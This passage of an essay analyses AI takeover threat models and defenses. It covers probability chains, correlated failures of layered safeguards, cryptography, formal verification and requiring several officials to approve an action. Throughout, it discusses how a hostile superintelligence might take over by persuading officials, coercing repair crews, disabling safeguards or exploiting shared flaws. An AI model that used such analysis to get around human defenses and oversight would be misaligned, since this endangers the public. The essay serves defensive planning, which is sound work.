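If disaster requires every item on a list to go wrong, then safety requires only one to go right, so the two men differ partly in which outcome they describe. But they also disagree about whether disaster requires every item to go wrong or just one. With six independent items, each with a 50 percent chance of going wrong, disaster has a 1.6 percent chance if all six must go wrong and a 98.4 percent chance if one failure is enough.

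Soares accepts that his items are correlated, so that a world able to solve one is more likely to solve the others, and that a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organization. He therefore does not simply multiply the probabilities. He thinks the correlation comes mostly from humanity's general competence, which he rates low. His example is the US government's response to COVID, which he says included banning private tests.

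Neither model gives much information about hardening. In Carlsmith's model, hardening would affect the fifth premise, and because the model multiplies the probabilities of its premises, halving that one from 40 to 20 percent would halve the total. But the 40 percent is a single judgment about the whole contest between humanity and the AIs, with no breakdown into routes or requirements. Soares does not list that contest as a premise. A commenter called titotal objected that his model treats the AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible, citing how quickly the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go. This is a reason to expect a very capable opponent, but it doesn't establish that such an opponent could keep a power station running.

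### The charge against long chains

Yudkowsky thinks people make a mistake with long chains of ANDs, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. According to his account, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), forecasters estimate the later stages without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have already happened, and they overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can bring the total as close to zero as they like. Ten stages at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, even if the event is practically certain.

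Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that cryonics has one main path with no significant alternatives. He had also wanted it to work, so he had no motive for inventing obstacles. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he still thought breaking a question into steps works better than guessing the answer directly, as businesses find when they estimate how many people will get through each step toward a purchase.

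Carlsmith had anticipated much of the criticism. He points out that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide real ANDs. He also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admits this is weak evidence because he had grown used to the longer version. He agrees with the critics that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so his total is a lower bound.

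The dispute resurfaced over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A reviewer who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity might escape, gave them probabilities of 10, 70, 70, 60 and 20 percent, and calculated a 2.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of committing all three parts of the fallacy. The reviewer had already said that he was conditioning on the failure of earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should.

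Harms illustrates the danger with his own chain of probabilities. Someone who assumed a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, merely because 99 percent sounded reasonable, would conclude that it has a 63 percent chance of killing everyone. He means this as a warning against making up numbers, but it also shows that the error can exaggerate a risk as easily as hide one. Multiplying modest-sounding probabilities for a long list of things that must go right for survival makes doom look nearly inevitable for the same bad reason.

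The charge therefore holds against careless chains, but not against multiplication itself. Parts of it apply less to a takeover tree, because the tree has only a few ANDs and each has several alternatives underneath. The complaint about conditional probabilities, however, applies strongly.

### Where the numbers go wrong

The takeover example treats the three requirements as independent, but they probably wouldn't be. An AI that had overcome armed resistance would find it easier to coerce repair crews. An AI with a deadly pathogen could also threaten to retaliate if anybody switched it off, so the pathogen would help it meet two requirements. If the chance of meeting the first requirement is 76 percent, and meeting it raises the chance of each later one to 90 percent, the chance of meeting all three is 62 percent, not 44. Chin adds that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures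 can interact in ways nobody foresaw, which is hard to draw as a tree.

Bayesian networks, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) treats as the main alternative to trees, can represent such links directly. According to Jackson and colleagues, these networks let the modeller make the success of a later stage depend on the earlier ones, but well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts. Defenses can also fail together, so modelling them requires the same care.

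Routes under an OR can also overlap. Sotala notes that his scenarios for an AI gaining a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gradually acquired power might then find a way to improve itself. Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. Five routes at 20 percent each add up to 100 percent, but the correct figure is about 67 percent if the routes are independent.

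Missing branches are harder to fix. Jackson and colleagues observe that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify clearly how their systems might fail, but that the failures of general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment can't be specified as clearly. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else, letting them add what they think of, and repeating the process, perhaps for months. Barrett and Baum added catch-all branches, but someone then has to estimate a probability for "other". In an early version of Kaufman's cryonics model, the "other" categories came to a 75 percent chance of failure.

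The effect of a missing branch depends on where it belongs in the tree. In the takeover example, hardening one requirement brought the total down to 20 percent. If the defenders had overlooked a fifth route under that requirement, open with probability 0.3, the true figure would be 31 percent. If the overlooked route bypassed all three requirements, also with probability 0.3, the true figure would be 44 percent, no lower than their original estimate. The tiny self-replicating machines that Cotra mentions might be a route of this kind. Overlooking a requirement has the opposite effect, because it makes the AI's task look easier than it is.

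A single capability can also open routes under every requirement. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI has many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them could be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans at science and engineering. If so, an AI that did well in one part of the tree would tend to do well in the others, as a superintelligence normally would.

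An AI that was extraordinarily good at persuasion could meet all three requirements by recruiting an armed following, winning a government's protection and hiring repair crews. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it is persuasive enough to meet all three this way, and that otherwise it can meet none of them this way. Each requirement taken alone still has a 76 percent chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all three rises from 44 to 50 percent. If the defenders cut the other three routes under one requirement to 0.1 and leave persuasion alone, that chance falls only to 38 percent. Closing all nine of the other routes would still leave 30 percent. The defenders still need to block only one requirement, but they have to block persuasion there as well.

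## Judging whether defenses fail together

The calculations so far have mostly treated routes as independent, but in practice defenses are often connected. A common cause is something that several defenses share, such as software or a supplier, that makes them hold or fail together. It helps the defender when it connects separate routes, any of which would be enough for the attacker, and helps the attacker when it connects several layers on the same route.

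### The arithmetic of a shared fate

In the earlier example of five independent routes, each open with probability 0.2, the attacker had a 67 percent chance of success. If all five instead depend on the same piece of software, so that they are either all open or all closed, the attacker's chance falls to 20 percent, even though each route is as likely to be open as before. If the routes are all open or all closed together half the time and independent the other half, the chance is 44 percent.

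In all three cases, an average of one of the five routes is open. When the routes are either all open or all closed, an attacker who needs only one gains nothing from the other four being open.

With layered defenses, by contrast, correlated failures hurt the defender. Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers, each of which fails with probability 0.2. If the layers fail independently, all three fail 0.8 percent of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 20 percent, the same as for a single layer.

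| | Independent | One fate half the time | One fate always |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five routes is open | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| All three layers on one route fail | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |

A small amount of correlation hurts layered defenses much more than it helps defenses on separate routes. If the defenses all hold or all fail together a tenth of the time, the chance that at least one of the five routes is breached falls from 67 to 63 percent, but the chance that all three layers fail rises from 0.8 to 2.7 percent. Adding layers doesn't solve this. If the layers hold or fail together half the time, the chance that they all fail stays above 10 percent however many there are.

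Both kinds of connection can occur in the takeover tree from the previous section, where the AI had a 44 percent chance with twelve independent routes, each open with probability 0.3. If the four routes under each requirement are either all open or all closed, the AI's chance falls to about 3 percent. If instead each route is open or closed together with one route under each of the other requirements, as the routes that rely on persuasion might be, the AI's chance rises to 76 percent.

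A shared flaw also changes which work is worth doing. If one flaw determines whether five routes are all open or all closed, closing four of them by other means does not lower the attacker's chance of success, because the fifth is still open whenever the flaw exists. In this case, the strong conclusion of the weakest-link argument is true. But halving the chance of the shared flaw would halve the attacker's chance.

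All the routes share the same attacker. Someone who gives each of five routes a 20 percent chance of being open to a superintelligence may do so because they are unsure how capable a superintelligence would be. If they think there is a 20 percent chance it could get through anything and an 80 percent chance it could get through none of the five, they should put the chance that at least one route is open at 20 percent, not 67 percent. By the same reasoning, they should put the chance that it gets through three layers of defense at 20 percent, not 0.8 percent. Treating such guesses as independent exaggerates both the danger of having many routes and the safety of having many layers.

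Defenses can also be connected in the opposite direction, so that strengthening one weakens another. In an invented example from an essay in The Course Correct, a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders. One of its neighbours has a stockpile of biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls largely remove that fear. In the extreme case, where closing one route always opens another, five routes could each be open only 20 percent of the time and the attacker would still always have an open one.

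### Measures that close many routes at once

Defenders are better off when attack routes succeed or fail together, so they can look for measures that make this happen, such as using memory-safe programming languages. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and an attacker may be able to exploit it with a malformed picture, web page or Bluetooth message. C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these flaws, while Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them automatically.

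Google has been writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust and other memory-safe languages. According to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. He published this figure before the year ended but expected it to be close to final.

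The number of these flaws fell too, so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common. Together, the figures imply that Android's yearly total fell from about 290 vulnerabilities to at most about 210. Google did not have to rewrite the old code to achieve this, because flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google had found one such flaw, which it fixed before release. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, and people have had longer to search the older code, but the extra time can't explain much of such a large difference.

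That one flaw was in a library for decoding images. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, places forbidden zones around some blocks. An attempt to exploit the flaw would have run into one of these zones and crashed the program. The allocator worked as a second layer of defense because it didn't depend on the programmer having written the code correctly.

Memory safety also makes other layers more reliable. Vander Stoep points out that attackers can chain memory-safety flaws together to get past several defenses, including ones designed to stop attacks on memory. When such flaws are common, several layers can fail for the same reason. Reducing them therefore helps with both halves of the problem, but only within computer security. It doesn't prevent an attacker from bribing an administrator, for example, and more than 80 percent of Android's vulnerabilities are now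 of other kinds.

Clean indoor air does something similar for disease. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters trap particles, and ultraviolet light damages microbes' genetic material. A vaccine has to match a particular pathogen, but these measures work against any pathogen that spreads through the air, including one not yet identified. In a room where the air mixes well, tripling the supply of clean air cuts the concentration of infectious particles to about a third. An AI that designed a dozen different airborne viruses would face much the same obstacle with each.

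Clean air wouldn't do much against a disease spread by food, water, insects or touch, and it helps less when people talk face to face. It also only reduces infection, so a sufficiently contagious pathogen might still spread. The equipment can also introduce a common cause of failure. If a building's ventilation runs on a networked control system, an intruder could switch it off before releasing a pathogen, whereas a portable filter with a manual switch would keep working.

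### The Swiss cheese model

Barten and Martin's recommendation is based on the usual picture of layered defense, which comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that represent its weaknesses. In a hospital, the layers might include alarms, staff and written procedures. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

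*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in each layer of defense as opening and closing at random, and notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". If the holes in different layers are also unrelated, we can multiply the layers' chances of failing, which is how three mediocre layers reach a combined failure chance of 0.8 percent.

Reason doesn't do this multiplication, and some of what he writes counts against it. He distinguishes active failures, such as a nurse's slip, from latent conditions, which are lasting weaknesses that designers and managers create. Understaffing, for example, could make a doctor more likely to prescribe the wrong dose and a pharmacist less likely to notice. He also mentions the operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, who switched off one safety system after another before the reactor exploded,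 so the holes in those defenses had a common cause.

A hostile AI would be more like the Chernobyl operators, who deliberately disabled safety systems, than like a series of chance failures. It could look for holes that already line up across the layers, wait until some do, or make new ones. The Swiss cheese model is still a good reason to build more than one layer, but multiplying the layers' failure probabilities requires evidence that they fail for different reasons.

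### Programs that made the same mistakes

The classic test of whether separate defenses fail independently comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, two versions will very rarely fail on the same input. Engineers had already relied on this idea in critical systems, including the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which used two separately written programs.

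Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students knew that the versions had to be independent and had instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

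The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right results on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the failure rates that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

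Knight and Leveson traced some of the joint failures to shared mistakes in geometry. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers didn't prevent the shared mistakes. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of them. One likely explanation is that some parts of the problem were harder than others, so people went wrong in the same places.

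The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that separate versions might be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, and did not conclude that they were useless.

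Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Of 69 attempts, using 23 AI models and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models made this mistake on exactly the same inputs.

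Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, roughly a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have averaged about 0.3 failures, based on their individual failure rates, an improvement of more than a thousandfold. Much of the actual gain came from outvoting one very bad program, without which the average for a single program would have been 173.

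Nobody in either experiment was trying to make the programs fail. An attacker who discovered the mistake about circles could have chosen inputs that made most of the faulty programs fail at once, and voting would not have stopped the attack.

### A backup that helped to cause an outage

Microsoft 365, which provides email and other office software, has two gateway systems that direct traffic to its servers. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft calls them "independent and heterogeneous". Services can move from one to the other if something goes wrong, so the second gateway is a layer of defense against the failure of the first.

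On 12 November 2026, this arrangement contributed to a worldwide outage. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the email gateway's servers had a dormant software defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July while fixing something else, and its tests had used different traffic and weaker hardware. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic was moved to the email gateway from the other one. About 14 percent of the server capacity was already offline when North America reached its busiest time of day.

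As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which became overloaded too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were down, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only. Safeguards meant to contain the problem to one part of the network also failed. The outage lasted almost 24 hours.

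CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage affected users in 74 countries and territories. Canadian hospitals and many government offices lost email, and Australia's spy agency and federal police were also affected. These organisations had little in common except their supplier, Microsoft. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces that couldn't receive crime reports online asked people with urgent problems to telephone. The telephone worked as a backup because it didn't run through Microsoft's gateway.

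Microsoft found no sign of an attack, lost no email permanently, and restored the service within about a day. The outage is therefore weak evidence about how much lasting damage an attacker could do, but good evidence about how many organisations one flaw can reach. An attacker who wanted to silence hospitals, police and ministries at once would normally have to break into each separately, but if they shared a supplier, one break-in could be enough. Sharing a supplier therefore hurts defenders when the attacker has to disable many targets, although it helps them when the attacker needs only one break-in to any target.

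Security products can create the same problem. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) compares this incident with Microsoft's outage. A government that required every hospital to install the same protective software would add a layer of defense at each one, but also give them all a new way to fail together.

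Backups can damage what they are supposed to protect. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that the day after Microsoft's outage began, services at the disaster recovery site of Workday, a company that runs payroll systems, unexpectedly wrote to its live databases and made their data inconsistent. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists Microsoft's planned remedies for its own outage, which include smaller failure zones and dividing up the gateway's capacity. Both reduce how much the parts share.

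### Questions to ask of a plan

A defense plan might list intrusions into hospitals, banks and power companies as separate routes, each with its own budget. If most of these organizations depend on the same operating system or login service, making it more secure could do more than any of the separate projects. The defenders should then check which routes this shared measure doesn't cover, just as cleaning the air doesn't protect people from contaminated water.

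**What do the layers share?** Answering this requires identifying what makes each layer work, because different brand names or programming languages are poor evidence of independence. A mutation that stops the immune system from recognising a pathogen can defeat a vaccine, but it doesn't affect an air filter, which works because of the size of the particles. Both might still depend on the same factory, electricity supply or health ministry. If the same AIs designed all the layers, the layers might also share a blind spot or deliberate sabotage.

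**Would one discovery break all the defenses?** The discovery could be a software flaw, a stolen password or an official who responds to threats. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures, rather than simply trusting redundancy. Defenders can do the same by imagining that the attacker has made a particular discovery and counting the layers that remain.

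A search of this kind will not find every common cause, and it is especially likely to miss one that only a superintelligence could discover. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A planner with three layers that each fail one time in a hundred might claim that all three will fail together only one time in a million. But if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unknown discovery that breaks all three, the chance that they all fail is about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth layer open to the same discovery would barely change it.

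## Judging whether a route can be closed against a smarter attacker

The second premise of the weakest-link argument is that at least one route stays open whatever the defenders do. Many people find this convincing because a superintelligence would be far cleverer than the designers of the defenses. That advantage could plausibly get it through many defenses, but not necessarily all of them, because some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. For example, no AI could find the largest prime number, since there isn't one, or guess a truly random number better than chance.

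How much an attacker gains from extra intelligence depends on what the defense relies on. It may rely on a mathematical or physical limit, such as the number of keys an intruder would have to try. It may rely on good engineering. A firewall, for example, keeps intruders out only if its programmers made no exploitable mistake. Or it may rely on human judgment, as when an official has to approve an order for dangerous DNA. Most defenses rely on more than one of these. An encrypted disk depends on the mathematics of the cipher, the program that applies it and the discretion of whoever knows the password.

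Defenses that rely only on good engineering look the weakest, because finding mistakes is an intellectual task. In a working draft on security policy, ekr (2026) writes that AI models are already very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders have made some progress in using them too, but attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

Physical limits apply to even the cleverest attacker. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of chaotic systems, in which uncertainties at the scale of atoms can grow until nobody could predict the motion of large objects. This rules out some plans that depend on exact prediction, but an attacker that can watch events and adjust doesn't need such a plan. Adjusting would take time, though, and might give people more chances to notice.

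### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), a RAND report, look for limits on which to build defenses against a superintelligence. They offer it as a hypothesis, not a finding, that such safeguards are feasible. The limits they have in mind come from computational complexity (how much work a calculation takes), information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They organise the problem with four terms from security engineering:

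- Primitives are the basic building blocks, such as a cipher or a source of random numbers.
- Protocols are the rules for combining them, such as how two people agree on a key.
- Practices are the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as who may enter the room where the keys are.
- Threat models describe exactly what the attacker can do.

The threat model matters most in judging whether a route can be closed, because "secure against a superintelligence" is too vague to test until someone specifies whether the AI can only intercept messages or can also bribe staff.

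In their illustration, Alice and Bob send a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. AIvan can at first find stored keys. As it becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add protection by moving their keys offline, where an AI can't reach them through a network.

But an offline computer can still leak. Security researchers have made one transmit on mobile phone frequencies by controlling how it accessed its memory, although they needed a hacked phone nearby to pick up the signal. Others recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. Alice and Bob therefore use Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals. (Against the camera, they would need to cover the light.)

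Alice and Bob then adopt post-quantum algorithms, ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. At the top of the ladder, AIvan can invent new physics, and they rely on a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a truly random key as long as the message itself.

### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

*Governable AI* (2025) argues that cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the keys stay secret and the underlying mathematical problems are hard. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people contributed a 128-core, 3-gigahertz processor, and each core tested one key per clock cycle. Together, the processors would test about 3 × 10²¹ keys per second and take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average to find the right one.

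That figure holds only if there is no shortcut, and a superintelligence might find one. For example, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, though much of the encryption on the internet relies on its being hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. The designers of post-quantum ciphers chose problems for which nobody knows a similar method, but they haven't proved that none exists.

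Complexity theory offers less reassurance than it seems to. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the field's results are mainly about methods that solve every instance of a problem as the problem grows. A superintelligence might only have to solve one instance, which could have some regularity it can exploit. For example, between 2006 and 2008, a programming error made the Debian operating system choose cryptographic keys of a given type and size from only about 32,768 possibilities, so an attacker could try them all.

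Pessimists sometimes make the same mistake in reverse when they conclude from computability theory that nobody could contain a superintelligence. The theory shows that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. This doesn't show that a particular program is unpredictable, and a guard who keeps a machine unplugged doesn't have to predict what it would do.

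### How a one-time pad works

Suppose Alice wants to send the message YES. She takes the next three random numbers from the pad, say 17, 3 and 8. She moves each letter forward by the corresponding number, starting again from A when she passes Z, and sends the result, PHA. Bob has the same pad, so he moves the letters back and reads YES. They never use those three numbers again.

AIvan can try all 26³ = 17,576 possible keys. One of them turns PHA back into YES, but another (2, 7, 2) turns it into NAY, and every other three-letter message also appears exactly once. Since all the keys were equally likely, PHA gives no reason to prefer any of these messages. In mathematical terms, for every message m and encrypted text c,

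P(m | c) = P(m)

so the probability that Alice sent a given message is the same after AIvan has seen the encrypted text as before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949. It doesn't depend on any problem being hard, so a better algorithm or an infinitely fast computer wouldn't help.

The one-time pad is a counterexample to the claim that greater intelligence opens any route, because it defeats every method of deciphering the message, including methods nobody has thought of.

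But it protects very little. AIvan can still see when Alice sends a message and roughly how long it is. AIvan can also tamper with the message. If it guesses that PHA stands for YES, it can send Bob EDG instead, which his pad turns into NAY. Alice and Bob can add a code that detects changes. Some of these codes are secure even against unlimited computing power, except for a small chance that the forger guesses correctly.

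The proof also assumes that the numbers in the pad are truly random, secret and never reused. In the 1940s American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because the Soviets had produced duplicate pages of key. If AIvan could invent new physics, it might use that physics to predict Alice's source of randomness or to read the pad through the shielding. More simply, it could read the message on Bob's screen, as Schneier's attacker did with PGP.

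The pad is also inconvenient. Alice has to get it to Bob securely in advance, and a gigabyte of messages uses up a gigabyte of pad. Two military headquarters might put up with this for their most important orders, but a hospital couldn't do it with every supplier and patient.

### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification applies mathematical proof to engineering. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. It rules out many common kinds of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the kernel, if set up correctly, stops a program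 from changing data it has no permission to change.

This seems to work against human attackers. In tests for the US defense research agency DARPA, professional hackers who already controlled one part of an uncrewed helicopter's seL4-based computer could not break out into the rest of it.

The proof has limits, however:

- It assumes that the hardware works as described.
- It assumes that some low-level code, such as the code that starts the machine, is correct.
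- It doesn't show that the specification is what people wanted, or that the other programs on the computer are safe.

An attack called Rowhammer exploits the assumption about hardware. A program that accesses some memory cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to write to. The proof would still be valid, but the chip would no longer behave as the proof assumes. In 2018, seL4's developers had to add a workaround for some chips after other researchers published a processor flaw called Meltdown. Even a proof extended down to the individual transistors would assume that they behave normally, and Rowhammer shows that they may not.

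Verification still helps defenders a lot. It leaves them with a fairly short list of assumptions to worry about, instead of thousands of lines of code that might contain a mistake. They can protect each assumption, for instance by using memory that resists Rowhammer.

The main obstacle has been the amount of work required. The original seL4 proof, including its tools, took about 20 person-years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verification practical for far more of the world's infrastructure, though it accepts that verification can't eliminate all risks. Defenders wouldn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a much simpler program can check every step. They would still have to make sure that the AI had proved the right property.

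### Officials who have to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call humans "side channels", meaning that an attacker could use them to get around a protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion might not work, and that an attacker who tries it is more likely to be detected. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret among them. Some methods divide a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, but two who pool their parts learn nothing about it. As with the one-time pad, no amount of computing power would help those two.

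Suppose an AI can persuade any given official with probability 0.3, and five officials must all approve an action. If their decisions are independent, the AI persuades all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If a single approach works on either all of them or none, the probability is 30 percent.

| Approvals required | Officials decide independently | One approach works on all or none |
|---|---|---|
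| One particular official | 30% | 30% |
| Any three out of five | 16% | 30% |
| All five | 0.24% | 30% |

An AI might not have to corrupt any of the officials if it could forge one intelligence report that convinced them approval was the right decision. To reduce that risk, the officials could use different sources of information, and at least one of them could confirm the facts in person.

Requiring everybody's approval also makes delays more likely. If each official is available 95 percent of the time, all five are available only 77 percent of the time, while at least three are available 99.9 percent of the time. A government that needed to act quickly might prefer the weaker rule of three approvals.

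Failed attempts can also expose the AI. Suppose it approaches the five officials one at a time and stops at the first refusal, and half of those who refuse report the conversation. If the officials decide independently, someone reports the AI about 50 percent of the time, roughly 200 times as often as the AI succeeds. If the same approach would persuade either all five officials or none of them, the AI succeeds 30 percent of the time and someone reports it 35 percent of the time.

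All these figures depend on the initial guess of 0.3. An AI that could persuade each official with probability 0.9 would win over all five 59 percent of the time even if they decided independently.

There is little direct evidence about what the number should be. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting him out. He won some games and lost others, but has never released the transcripts, so nobody can check how he won. The results suggest that one gatekeeper isn't reliable even against a human persuader. They don't show how several gatekeepers would do, or how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be.

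### Barten's objections

Otto Barten, who wrote the essay on offense and defense with Sammy Martin, argues in a commentary that the safeguards proposed in the RAND report are too weak. He still welcomes the attempt, because defenses at the point of harm would work no matter who was responsible for the AI, even if it was a criminal who had downloaded a freely available model.

Barten's most direct objection is that humans have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, got into an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection. An attacker can talk people into opening a Faraday cage or giving away a key, and an AI might not need much bandwidth to do harm. Barten quotes the report as suggesting that many existing safeguards might be enough to keep out an "arbitrarily intelligent AI agent", which he says is clearly incorrect.

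He is right that nobody should assume this. But Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim less in their summary of the report, describing the goal as "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition". Stuxnet fits that description well. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, spent years on it and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. Security researchers then found it, and Iran went on enriching uranium. The lack of an internet connection made the attackers' task harder but didn't keep them out. A superintelligence might do the same work much faster, and the extra difficulty would matter to it only as lost time or added risk.

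Barten also doubts that anyone could put the defenses in place soon enough. The report says that security must be repeatedly and thoroughly re-evaluated, which he thinks could take years, while an AI might improve much faster than that. Defenders would also have a lot to protect, including weapons, water supplies, food, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, and few decision-makers currently take the threat seriously. Making an attack harder doesn't answer this objection, because the defenses that would do so have to be installed first.

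His remaining objection is that an AI might discover new science and turn it into a weapon, as humans did with the atomic bomb, or divert a large object from space toward the Earth. He points out that no amount of cryptography would help. RAND would presumably reply that such projects still take time, energy and materials, and that people might notice them. This is a reason to watch for unusual activity, but it gives much less assurance than the proof of the one-time pad's security.

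### Leaving the AI without an option

Carlsmith asks more generally whether people could leave a superintelligent AI with no option that has a non-trivial chance of leading to takeover. He calls attempts to limit what an AI can do "option control" and attempts to shape what it wants "motivation control". If option control succeeded completely, the AI's goals would not matter for preventing a takeover. An AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, and hardening changes the environment.

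Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that a superintelligence could use strategies beyond human ability. People might fail to block a strategy because they couldn't think of it, or they might not recognise it until it was too late. Even if the AI used only strategies people could think of, there might be too many to list. He is therefore quite pessimistic about whether humans with help only from fairly weak AIs could block every route open to a full superintelligence in a complex real-world setting.

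Stronger AIs could help find routes that defenders have missed, but if they were all willing to cooperate with the attacker, they could take over together. Carlsmith finds it "worryingly plausible", though not obvious, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another. He also thinks researchers have paid too little attention to option control, especially for AIs at or somewhat above human level. Defenders presumably have a better chance of anticipating those AIs' plans.

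Nobody can know in advance how many routes are missing from the list, and defenders can't deliberately close a route nobody has thought of. The proofs for seL4 and the one-time pad cover unknown attacks, but only within their assumptions, and an AI might be able to take over without breaking into Alice's computer or reading her messages. Defenders can ask experts and the best available AIs to look for other routes, and should close the ones they find. If the search finds nothing, there may be no more routes, or finding them may take a superintelligence.

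## Estimating what it costs to find a gap

The third premise of the weakest-link argument is that the attacker finds the open route, but a gap can go undiscovered for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of tests at the AI company Anthropic, reports that for 27 years the operating system OpenBSD had a flaw that would have let an attacker crash its machines over a network. OpenBSD's main selling point is its security, yet nobody seems to have noticed the flaw until an AI model found it. How long a defense with a gap holds depends on how much searching the gap takes to find, and on whether the search gives the attacker away.

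### Searching offline and searching live

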